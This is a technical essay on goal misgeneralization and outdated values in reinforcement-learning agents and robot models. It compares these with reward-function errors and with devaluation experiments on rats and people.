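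In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so location was not a clue. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, after the researchers excluded cases where it had to cross the line to get there. The training rewards did not distinguish between colour and shape as the goal, so the choice reflects the agent's inductive biases. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, agents trained to reach a coloured shape usually generalised more by shape than by colour. Their choices were also fairly coherent, even though training had not determined which feature they should pursue. When researchers fitted a score for each object to some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the remaining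 pairs.

Keys and Chests is the closest example of a means that has lost its use. The agent collects keys in a maze and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, while the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen, leaving chests unopened.

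During training, every key could be used to open a chest. With five keys and ten chests, for example, opening a chest leaves four keys and nine chests, so there are still five more chests than keys, and this gap stays the same after every chest. Collecting every key was therefore always compatible with opening as many chests as possible. With ten keys and five chests, however, an agent that already holds five keys has no use for another, and collecting more delays the reward. If γ is 0.99 and the last chest is 4 steps away, opening it immediately has a discounted value of 0.96 times the reward, while first taking 20 steps to collect spare keys reduces this to 0.79.

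In the emptied-chest example, the key lost its value because the chest stopped giving a reward. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest is still rewarded, but the agent has never had to learn when to stop collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because getting a key was correlated with the reward for opening a chest but happened more often.

### A wrong value that was never updated wrongly

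The agents in these experiments had a critic as well as a policy, so Langosco and colleagues could examine a stored value directly. They recorded the critic's estimate of future reward for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also checked which parts of an image most affected the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

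This is what one would expect from the training levels. Whenever the agent approached the end wall, the coin was there too, so the wall alone was enough to predict a reward of 10. The critic's high estimate was accurate on all of those levels. On a level with the coin elsewhere, the same estimate is wrong, although the reward rule has not changed and the estimate was never correct for such a level. An engineer who finds an inflated stored value therefore cannot conclude that it is stale.

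The policy and the critic had learned different proxies. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall. If the policy had been seeking the places the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped there or turned back. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right.

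The critic helps to train the policy, but it could teach the policy to reach the wall without teaching it to stop there. The agent could not go past the wall on a training level, so "move right" and "move to the wall" led to the same place. Langosco and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different inductive biases in the critic and the policy.

The critic's estimates therefore don't reliably predict what the policy will do. Someone who read only those estimates would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that a policy could misgeneralize even if the critic had learned the true values.

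### When exceptions are too rare

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show that whether a few exceptions in training are enough to prevent the problem depends on the task, so the CoinRun result may not carry over to other tasks. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing, because an agent can reach the corner without touching the cheese.

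Training may still accept an agent that follows the proxy if only a few levels are distinguishing. Suppose the returns on each level range from 0 to 1, and a proportion α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always follows the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, or 0.01 if 1% of the levels are distinguishing. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average return is within some small amount ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, an agent that always follows the proxy meets that standard, but it can then fail badly in a setting where most levels are distinguishing.

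Like the 2026 theorem, this result shows only that the failure is possible, but it doesn't require training to be perfectly ambiguous. Some training rewards can count against the proxy, as long as they have too little effect on the average. Monster Gridworld's 25-step agent was trained under these conditions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the prediction in three grid games. They varied the proportion of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and ran comparisons at 0% and 100%. In versions of the cheese maze and Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third game, the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish, and about 1% was enough to prevent the failure. Training for substantially longer made the agents in the dish game only slightly more reliable. Methods that select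 levels on which the agent falls short often prevented the failure at lower proportions.

The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. Langosco and colleagues did not test smaller nonzero proportions, so the minimum is unknown even for that game. A designer who knows that training included some exceptions still needs to know whether they were frequent enough, and whether ignoring them reduced the agent's reward enough, to change what it learned.

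Sometimes exceptions are rare because the agent isn't yet skilled enough to cause them. Shah and colleagues placed an agent in a small world where it earned rewards by chopping down trees. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best long-term strategy was to leave some alone. The agent learned continuously, and its world was never reset. At first it was so bad at chopping that trees were usually plentiful, and any improvement earned it more reward. This experience was consistent with both the goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible.

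Once the agent became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees in most copies of the world, then spent a long time earning almost nothing before it learned to hold back. In a harsher version, where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent also wiped them out and could not recover. The agent's own success had put it in a situation it had little experience with.

### Robots that reach for the old place

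It is much harder to say how often goal misgeneralization occurs outside experiments designed to produce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still uses the coin experiment to illustrate it, and its explanation gives no rate for deployed systems. The report describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, although the agent continued past that point when the wall was permeable.

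Some of the most relevant recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. Many of them learn by imitating demonstrations, so there may be no reward in the usual sense, but the same ambiguity can arise. If a bottle stands in the same place in every demonstration, "reach for the bottle" and "reach for that place" fit the data equally well.

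In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered a widely used set of simulated robot tasks on which leading models succeeded more than 90% of the time. The standard test scenes were almost identical to the training scenes. When the researchers moved the objects, success rates fell sharply, and the robot arm often went to where the object used to be. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still made a grasping motion where the bottle normally stood. One model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, while the other two models tested, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero.

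Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six such models by swapping the requested object with another and recording where the gripper first closed. Five models almost always closed it where the requested object had been. π0.5 usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

This test could not show whether the models relied on the scene or on the instruction, because both were associated with the object's old location. A follow-up test left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to the location from the scene's original task. The others, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. Two models that fail in the same way when an object moves may therefore have learned different proxies.

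These figures measure how often the models fail once someone has moved the object. They are not failure rates in deployment, because they don't measure how often objects will be out of place in ordinary use. *When Listening Becomes Easier (2026)* describes the wider pattern as shortcut learning, in which robot models succeed often in familiar conditions but follow irrelevant visual cues when conditions change.

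Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the models are capable of. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to memorisation, and a robot that only replays a movement would have a capability problem. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that π0.5 does more than replay movements. Inside the model, information about the requested object can reach the part that chooses actions by way of the image, and this route helps the arm find the object's current position. The instruction also affects the actions directly, which tends to draw the arm to the object's old position.

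The researchers blocked each route in turn and used a stricter count of how often the model reached the moved object. The unaltered model reached it in 29 of 200 episodes, compared with none when the route through the image was blocked and 64 when the direct route was blocked. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. Both routes led to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary testing could not have revealed the conflict.

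A further adjustment strengthened the route through the image without retraining, and raised π0.5's rate of reaching moved objects from 22.0% to 52.6%. This suggests that the model already had some of the ability it needed, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. The older π0 showed no sign of this ability. Blocking either route never led it to the moved object, and its internal attention to an object's name did not follow the object when it moved. Under the same definition, π0's failure looks more like a lack of capability, even though its arm goes to the same wrong place.

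## Can the same behaviour have both causes, or neither?

The robot models π0.5 and π0 reached for the same empty spot, though one apparently had the skill to do better and the other did not. Stale values and misgeneralized goals can likewise produce identical behaviour. An agent's history helps explain its behaviour only if there is a rule for inferring the cause from that history.

### Changed payoff or new situation

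The standard machine learning distinction between covariate shift and concept shift can supply such a rule. In covariate shift, a system meets different inputs X from those in training, but the right output Y for each input stays the same, so P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. In concept shift, the right output for a given input changes, so P(Y | X) changes.

*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates covariate shift and concept shift with a neural network that controls traffic lights using the number of vehicles in each lane. If traffic volumes change, the network may receive lane counts that were rare in training, which is covariate shift. Concept shift occurs if the same lane counts lead to very different traffic over the next few minutes than they did before.

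Extending this distinction to an agent's goals gives a criterion for telling the two explanations apart, although it is a proposal and not an established test:

- **Changed payoff.** The same observation and action now lead to a different reward. If the best action used to be fetching a shield and is now ignoring it, no fixed policy is right both before and after the change. Earlier training on the same observations could not have taught the new action, so the agent needs new information.
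- **New situation.** The reward rule is the same, but the agent meets observations that training did not contain. One policy can be right for the old and new observations alike, so broader training could have produced it without any later update.

The literature on concept shift supports the first half. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outputs, so handling them requires a later phase of learning. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) treats concept shift as the more radical change because the learner has to revise its old predictions, not just extend them to new inputs.

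In the original Monster Gridworld, the 25-step agent faced a new situation once the monsters were gone. Broader training could have prevented its mistake, since the 100-step agent trained under the same reward rule but also met boards without monsters, and it avoided the mistake. In the hypothetical version with harmless monsters, the payoff itself changed. Another three billion steps of training under the old rule, on any mixture of boards, would not teach the agent about the change, because unshielded collisions would still cost it a point. It can learn that collisions are now harmless only from something that happens after the rule changes.

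The classification depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose red monsters have always been dangerous and green ones harmless. An agent that trained with both could have learned to ignore shields on boards with only green monsters, but an agent that trained only with red monsters and then collects shields against green ones has misgeneralized.

The criterion is also hard to apply when training and later conditions have nothing in common. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of concept shift fail when training and test inputs do not overlap, because they compare the right outputs for the same input. An engineer can read a game's program to find out what reward an unseen board would have given, but outside a game there may be no such record.

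Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish what changed from when it changed. They list five things that can change: the starting conditions, the observations, the mechanism that turns a policy into actions, the dynamics of the world, and the reward. The label "out of distribution" therefore does not show whether the payoff changed. A reward change may come between training and deployment or while the agent is running. They leave open how to identify an unknown change from an agent's data alone.

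One agent can have both problems. Suppose the 25-step agent is tested on 200-step episodes after the monsters have become harmless. The surplus shields it collects among visible monsters come from a stale value, and those it collects on empty boards come from goal misgeneralization. The criterion implies that longer training episodes under the old rule would have prevented only the surplus on empty boards, but nobody has reported testing this prediction.

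### Can a frozen network be out of date?

Engineers often freeze a network's weights after training, but its values can still become stale. A printed railway timetable can't update itself either, yet one that was right until the trains changed is different from one that contained a misprint. Better proofreading would have prevented only the misprint, because proofreading can't predict a new timetable.

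"Stale" therefore describes how a network's training relates to its present conditions, and does not imply that the network could have corrected itself. But freezing the network removes one possible clue, because neither a stale value nor a misgeneralized goal will then fade with experience.

The word "value" may fit a frozen network less well. If the network is only a policy, it may contain no estimate of what a shield is worth, just as some habits may involve no estimate of what an outcome is worth. In that case, it is safer to call the policy outdated, not the value.

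### Following the wrong partner

An agent with frozen weights can still adapt if its network has a memory, because it can respond to what happened earlier in an episode. Training shapes how it responds. This can go wrong, as it did for the agent that followed its partner between coloured spheres in Shah and colleagues' Cultural Transmission environment.

The correct order of the spheres was random in each episode, so the agent could not store it in its weights. It had to learn the order during the episode, either from its partner's route or from its own rewards. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent learned to remember the order afterwards. Following the partner earned no reward in itself, but the agent was also trained to predict the partner's relative position.

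In the test, the misleading partner stayed throughout. A sensible agent would have followed it at first, noticed the penalty and started exploring, but this agent kept following it. Shah and colleagues designed several of their other examples to produce this kind of failure, but not this one.

The agent has a memory, so its observations include the partner's route and the penalties so far. A partner whose route leads to penalties was therefore a new situation. Shah and colleagues report that the team that built the agent proposed training it with a wider range of partners, a remedy consistent with the criterion. If the observation were only the agent's current view, the case would look like a changed payoff, because visiting the purple sphere after the yellow one earns a reward in some episodes and a penalty in others.

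The agent's persistence resembles a failure to update, but training had shaped how the agent updated. In training, it could reliably learn the order by following its partner, and this way of learning may itself have misgeneralized. The experiment does not show whether the agent ignored its rewards or gave them too little weight compared with the partner's route.

### An agent that never stops learning

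Tree Gridworld, the tree-chopping experiment by Shah and colleagues, tests the criterion on an agent whose weights keep changing. The board measures 10 by 10 squares and holds up to ten trees, each worth a reward of 1 when the agent chops it down. With n trees standing, and n below ten, the probability that a new one appears is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

The chance that a new tree appears at each step is about 0.29 with nine trees left, 0.17 with three and 0.09 with one. With none left, it is one in a million, so the agent can expect to wait a million steps for the next tree.

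Shah and colleagues measured the agent's "affinity" for trees by how much it chopped, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and a greedy one about 1. Shortly before the collapse, the agent still had a clear affinity for trees when only one to three were left. After a long period of almost no reward, its affinity when one to three trees were left was close to zero. It eventually learned to leave trees alone when there were six or fewer and to chop when there were seven or more. Its boards then usually held between six and nine trees.

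The rules of the game never changed, and restraint was always the best long-term policy when trees were scarce. Sparse boards were therefore a new situation under the criterion, which fits Shah and colleagues' view that the case is goal misgeneralization. They apply their definition to a continuously learning agent by treating everything it has experienced up to a given moment as its training data.

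However, a situation's value depends on how the agent will act afterwards. A clumsy agent loses little by felling one of the last three trees, since others will probably grow before it manages to chop again. A skilled agent may quickly fell the other two as well, leaving the board bare. An estimate of value learned while the agent was clumsy could therefore have been correct at the time and become outdated as the agent improved. Shah and colleagues did not test for this.

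Whether such an estimate counts as stale depends partly on the definition. The agent changed, but the world and the reward did not. Wibowo and colleagues do not automatically count a mismatch caused by the agent's own learning as a change in the environment, which favours classifying the case as a new situation.

The agent's recovery does not distinguish between the two explanations. Each new stretch of experience broadened the agent's training and also updated its old estimates, so both explanations predict that it could eventually improve.

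### One kind of failure, two, or a scale

Published definitions of goal misgeneralization do not mention stale values, so any account of how the two relate is partly a reconstruction. Three positions seem defensible.

The first treats staleness as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' definition supports this, because it concerns how an agent behaves and does not require the agent to represent a goal internally. The agent facing harmless monsters collects shields competently, and a little retraining could presumably redirect it to apples. Someone who judged only its behaviour would have no reason to classify it separately.

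Shah and colleagues also discuss "fixed" features, which never vary during training. Their hypothetical example is an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met friends in restaurants, so the assistant might have learned to book restaurants rather than whatever she prefers. During the pandemic, it keeps suggesting restaurants even after she asks for a video call. On this view, a payoff that stayed the same throughout training is also a fixed feature, so the goals of collecting shields "when monsters are present" and "when monsters cost points" led to the same behaviour under the old rule, and the agent learned the wrong goal.

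This argument fits poorly with the general account of misgeneralization that Shah and colleagues give before their definition. That account requires two settings of a network's parameters that both do well in training but behave differently in the test. If the observations are the same before and after the payoff changes, any fixed policy that collects shields among monsters in training must also do so afterwards. No setting does well in both training and the test, so this is not a case where the agent generalised wrongly but could have generalised well.

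The scheduler differs in this respect, because Alice's request for a video call is a new observation. Shah and colleagues also describe a well-behaved assistant that receives the same opening request as before the pandemic and asks whether Alice wants to meet in person or online. Training could have taught the assistant in advance to ask this, and asking works whatever she now prefers. Broader training can therefore prepare an agent for a changed payoff by teaching it to check, but the agent still needs new information to learn the answer.

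The second position is that outdated values and misgeneralized goals are separate causes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues implicitly support this in how they define the shift that exposes a misgeneralized goal. They keep the true goal and the proxy goal fixed and change only the proportion of levels that distinguish them, which rises from α in training to β in deployment. Their main concern is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. A change in the reward rule falls outside this definition.

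Wibowo and colleagues changed different components of small grid worlds while three standard learning algorithms were running. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which component had changed, and none did best throughout. These experiments tested how well algorithms recover, not why an agent pursues a particular goal, but they give some practical support for distinguishing between kinds of change, since an algorithm that recovers well from one kind may not recover well from another.

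The third position puts the two explanations at opposite ends of a scale of how much evidence training contained against the mistaken behaviour. Training contained none in the harmless-monsters case and a little for the 25-step agent. Change can also be gradual, as in ageing systems, which *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives as an example of concept drift.

A further version of Monster Gridworld shows the appeal of this view. Suppose monsters are harmless in 1% of training episodes but look the same as dangerous ones. A shield that would be worth 0.90 if every monster were dangerous is worth 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.89, on average, so the agent should still collect it. If monsters later become harmless in every episode, the shield's average value falls to 0, even though the agent met both kinds of episode in training. An agent that could observe and remember its rewards might also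 have learned to stop collecting shields after a harmless collision.

The scale describes the evidence available in training, but it combines two things that can vary independently, since an agent may face a changed payoff, a new situation, both or neither. Treating the causes as separate and allowing them to occur together is more useful for diagnosis because it preserves information about which kind of training would have helped.

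### When the reward itself is wrong

An agent may pursue a useless end because its reward function, the rule that calculates its reward, favours that end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study reward functions that give credit for reaching a means as if it were worth having for its own sake. For example, if a person chooses vegetables over ice cream, an assistant might conclude that she enjoys them, when in fact she dislikes them and eats them only for her health.

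Their mathematical example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1. From there, it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. An agent that always tries to move earns on average

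ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

per step. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.19. Now suppose that the reward function mistakenly gives +1 in the intermediate state instead of −1. Moving on would earn an average of 0.21 under this function, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues describe the general error with the equation

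c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the mistaken one, and V* is a state's value for future reward under the best policy. The constants c and k only change the scale. The degree of confusion, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, however small, there are values of M and ε for which an agent that maximises r̂ stays in the intermediate state.

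Such errors can come from learning rewards from people's choices. Someone comparing two clips of an agent's behaviour may favour the one that ends in a promising position, even if neither contains any reward. A common learning method assumes that the choice reflects only the rewards within the clips. If each clip is a single step, comparisons link all the states, and there is enough data, this method learns V*, up to a constant, instead of the reward. Marklund and colleagues connect this with an earlier experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of getting the key.

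That agent was doing what its reward function favoured, so neither a stale value nor goal misgeneralization is needed to explain its behaviour. Engineers can check for this problem by looking at the reward the agent receives for the means alone. In Monster Gridworld, a shield gives a reward of 0, which rules this problem out. A learned reward function can also become outdated if people rated a means highly while it was useful and nobody collected new ratings after it stopped being useful.

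### Lack of skill

An agent may also fail because it cannot do what the intended goal requires. Shah and colleagues illustrate how this differs from learning the wrong goal with an assistant that books flights by weighting cost, stops and night travel. Alice dislikes all three, and in both training examples she picks the only non-stop flight. Her choices are also consistent with liking expensive night flights but disliking stops even more. If the assistant learns those weights, it may later book the worst flight available.

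Changing the three weights would fix this immediately, so the assistant has the necessary capability but the wrong goal. If it were asked to find the flight with the fewest daytime legs, it would lack the capability, because it has no feature for daytime flights and changing the weights would not help. In Tree Gridworld, by contrast, a lack of capability hid the problem at first.

### Persistence that pays on average

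Sometimes an agent pursues a useless end because checking first would lose more reward than it gains. Suppose a trip to a full chest yields a reward of 9 and a rival option yields 5, but the chest is empty on 5% of trips. An agent that never checks earns an average of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. If checking reduces the reward by 0.5 but lets the agent take the rival option whenever the chest is empty, the average is 8.55 + 0.05 × 5 − 0.5 = 8.30. The agent does better by not checking, even though it wastes one trip in twenty. Its estimate of the average is correct, and more training under the same conditions would give it no reason to change. Checking would raise the average only if the chest were empty more than 10% of the time.

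In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O’Reilly argue that human persistence can have similar advantages. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can spend the day planning the shopping instead of comparing recipes, and is less likely to buy a takeaway on the way home. A concrete goal can also motivate people when its underlying purpose is too abstract to guide each action. People may play football for exercise or company, but once the game starts they try to win, and they may keep trying after the game has stopped providing either.

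This stubbornness does not depend on a long history of reward. In one study that Holton and colleagues review, adults and children chose between two goals before learning their costs, and tended to stick with their choice afterwards even though they had not yet invested anything in it. In another, people increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives but still responded when their current goal lost value. A stale value would not explain that response, because people had registered the drop.

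Persistence can also go too far. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, asked people to collect sets of seven tokens and rewarded them only for complete sets. Participants could switch between three kinds of token without losing progress. In some blocks, one kind had an 80% chance of appearing when chosen and the others 20%, and the most likely kind changed every 30 rounds.

Sticking with a nearly finished set is sometimes right. With six of seven tokens and a 20% chance of gaining another each round, finishing takes 5 rounds on average, compared with 8.75 for starting a new set at 80%. With five tokens at 20%, however, finishing takes 10 rounds, while completing a set that has two tokens at 80% takes 6.25. Participants favoured the set with the most progress more often than a simulated agent that estimated which set it could finish soonest.

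Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this with "momentum", a value that builds up as a person makes progress and carries over to later rounds. In *Building agency*, a doctoral thesis defended in May 2026, Aenugu describes momentum as a simple approximation of how soon a goal will be complete. When the odds change, some of that momentum still reflects progress made under the old odds, so a strategy that saves effort overall can itself produce outdated estimates.

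## What does the devaluation test show in animals and people?

In everyday life, it is hard to tell whether someone pursues an end because it still pays or because it used to. In the devaluation test, experimenters rule out the first explanation by making a reward worthless, then check whether an animal or person still works for it. Psychologists have used the test since the early 1980s to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions, which an animal chooses because it expects and wants their results. Of the established experiments on animals and people, it comes closest to a test for outdated values.

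### Training, illness and an empty food tray

With rats, the test has three stages:

1. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. A short course of training might take four daily sessions, and a long one fifteen.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats the same food and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. After several such pairings, it eats much less of the food. Some experimenters instead let the rat eat until it wants no more.
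3. The experimenters return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and count how often the rat presses it.

A rat that plans can combine two facts it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant, so it should press less from the start. A rat that relies on a cached value for pressing should keep pressing as before, like the agent that set off to fetch the key after learning separately that the chest was empty.

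The last stage works only if the experimenters withhold the food. If each press delivered a pellet that now disgusted the rat, temporal-difference learning would lower the value of pressing every time. The agent at the fork needed only six trips to change its choice under those conditions, and a rat can press a lever six times quickly. Over a whole session, a rat with an outdated cached value might then behave much like one that had planned from the beginning.

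Psychologists call testing without reward "extinction". A rat that presses and gets nothing can still learn from that, so it may press less often even if it still likes the food. Experimenters therefore need a comparison group whose food has kept its value. In some human experiments, they hide the results but tell participants that their responses still count. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) call this "nominal extinction" in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* and note that it allows a longer test.

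Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They also gave the rats another food that did not depend on pressing, which helps to separate an aversion to the earned food from a general effect of illness. In the extinction test, rats that had felt ill after eating the pellets pressed less than rats whose illness had not followed the pellets. The rats that pressed less had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked, so a cached value for pressing cannot explain why they pressed less.

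Longer training changes the result. In de Wit and colleagues' summary of the animal research, rats with moderate training work less for a devalued food, while rats with extensive training keep pressing the lever. Adams published an early demonstration of this in 1982. The usual explanation is that repetition shifts control from a goal-directed system to a habit system, in which the sight of the chamber and lever is enough to trigger pressing.

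The overtrained rat has the history that the outdated-value explanation requires, but the test measures only lever presses, so it doesn't show what inside the rat failed to change.

### Tasting the food in a new state

A rat may know what a lever delivers and still misjudge how much it wants the result. Dickinson and Balleine investigated this by changing rats' needs instead of making them ill. Byrnes, who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, describes their work in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. While hungry, the rats learned that a lever gave sugar-water and a chain gave food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with both devices disconnected so that neither gave anything. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although thirsty rats should prefer the lever.

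Other rats had first received sugar-water and pellets at irregular times, with no lever or chain to operate. Those that were thirsty at the time later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, but those that were hungry showed no preference. The rats apparently had to drink sugar-water when thirsty to learn how good it was in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

Incentive learning also matters when a reward loses value. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then tested them when they were full. The rats pressed less only if they had previously eaten that food while full. Rats without this experience kept pressing frequently but did not then open the flap of the food tray. Byrnes imagines such a rat setting off towards the food, realising on the way that it isn't hungry, and later returning to the lever because pressing still seems like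 a good idea.

The rat's behaviour resembles the emptied-chest example, in which the chest's value fell before the key's. The last step before the food already reflects the rat's present needs, but an earlier step does not. If the rat presses because it expects the food and remembers how good the food was when it was hungry, it is planning with an outdated value for the outcome. It can make this mistake without a cached value for pressing.

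Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt nausea only when he came close to the stalls, and he gagged when he tasted the fruit. In Byrnes's interpretation, tasting the fruit again taught him not to seek watermelon in future, which the illness alone had not done.

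In a devaluation test, a rat that became ill once and never tasted the food again might keep pressing the lever because it has not yet learned that it dislikes the food. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment had several pairings of pellets with illness, so they tasted the pellets again after first becoming ill. An experimenter who doesn't let the rats taste the food again could mistake a lack of incentive learning for a habit.

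### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Another experiment seems to show that rats can revalue an outcome without any such experience. Robinson and Berridge repeatedly showed rats a metal stick that came out of the wall with a sound. After eight seconds, the stick withdrew and a device sprayed extremely salty water into each rat's mouth. The rats learned to dislike the stick, and one kept as far away from it as possible.

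The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that produce a severe craving for salt. The rats had never been seriously short of salt. When the stick next appeared, without any salty water, they went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. A cached value based only on past reward would have kept them away, because every earlier encounter with the stick had ended badly.

Byrnes proposes that a change in bodily state can affect behaviour by two routes. The first depends on a general prediction of how well things are going, which he compares to the critic in an artificial agent. The animal learns this prediction from experience, so a thirsty rat can place a high value on a distant drink only after it has tried that drink while thirsty.

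The second route uses more specific predictions, such as that a salty taste is about to arrive. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to these predictions according to what the body needs. When the rat lacks salt, the same prediction produces attraction instead of disgust, without the rat having to learn anything new.

Byrnes suggests that the specific predictions fade quickly when the outcome is several steps or seconds away. In the salt experiment, the taste followed the stick immediately, whereas in the sugar-water experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. Two results support this explanation. Rats adjusted their flap-opening but not their lever-pressing, and in a 1995 follow-up, incentive learning mattered more for distant consequences than for almost immediate ones.

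A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas looks like a counterexample at first. Rats could get salty water behind one door and plain water behind another. For one group, pressing a lever opened the door to the salty water, while the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the doors were swapped. When the experimenters made the rats crave salt and disconnected the lever, the craving affected how much the rats pressed, even though reaching the water had always taken several steps.

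However, both groups pressed equally often, including the one whose lever had never produced salt. Byrnes concludes that being in the cage made the rats expect salt and become excited, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do in that state. Their behaviour responded to salt's new value, but not because they had worked out that the lever would produce it. A change in responding is therefore good evidence of planning only if the experiment also shows that the change occurs only for the action that produces the outcome.

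Byrnes offers his account as a hypothesis and gives other possible explanations for the salt result. The rats' ordinary feed probably contained a little salt, and they may occasionally have been slightly short of it, so they could have generalised from those experiences. Other researchers met a similar problem when they used weaker sugar-water and found that thirsty rats pressed for it without special experience. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that it tasted like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. It is hard to be sure that an animal has never had the relevant experience.

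### People who plan more adjust more

Researchers can measure how a person learns an action and later devalue the outcome of that same action. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) did this with 90 participants recruited online. The participants alternated between two games, one for gold coins and one for silver, with each coin worth 25 cents. On each turn, they paid 1 cent to choose between two pictures. One picture led to a particular second screen 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, while the other picture had the opposite odds. The chance of finding a coin on each second screen changed slowly.

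People's choices after an unusual transition show how they learn. Suppose a participant chooses the left picture, arrives at the screen that usually follows the right one, and wins a coin. A model-free learner credits the left picture and tends to choose it again. A model-based learner recognises that the right picture leads to that screen more often and tends to switch. Gillan and colleagues used these patterns to calculate separate scores for model-free and model-based learning.

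After 200 turns, Gillan and colleagues told participants that the container for one colour of coin was full, so further coins of that colour would be worthless. Participants then had ten turns in each game without seeing the results. The best response was to stop paying to play for the worthless coins. The researchers subtracted the number of responses in the game with worthless coins from the number in the other game. A person who never responded in the first and always responded in the second scored 10, and a person who responded equally often in both scored 0.

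Participants who planned more during training were more sensitive to the devaluation. An increase of one standard deviation in the model-based score predicted a 1.26-point increase in sensitivity. The model-free score had no clear effect (estimate 0.18, standard error 0.43).

The participants generally understood which coins had lost their value. Given four seconds to collect coins freely from a mixed display, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. How well they distinguished the coins in this check did not predict whether they stopped playing for the worthless ones. A person can therefore ignore a worthless coin that is free to take and still pay for a chance to win one.

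Gillan and colleagues repeated the study with 95 new participants, who now chose between an action that usually led to the worthless coins and one that usually led to the valuable coins. Model-based learning again predicted sensitivity to devaluation, and model-free learning did not. Differences in how well participants understood the task did not explain this relationship. But the result is a correlation, so it does not prove that planning during training caused the later sensitivity.

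If strong cached values caused the persistence, people with higher model-free scores might be expected to persist more. Gillan and colleagues found no sign of this. They caution against reading too much into a negative result, and suggest that cached values may act as a default that planning can override. In that case, persistence would depend mainly on how much a person plans.

### Five attempts to create habits by repetition

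Based on the animal research, people should also become less sensitive to devaluation as they repeat an action. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2018, they knew of one human experiment that had shown this. Tricomi and colleagues published that experiment in 2009. They had 31 people press keys for snacks. After eating their fill of one snack, people who had trained for one day pressed less for it, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

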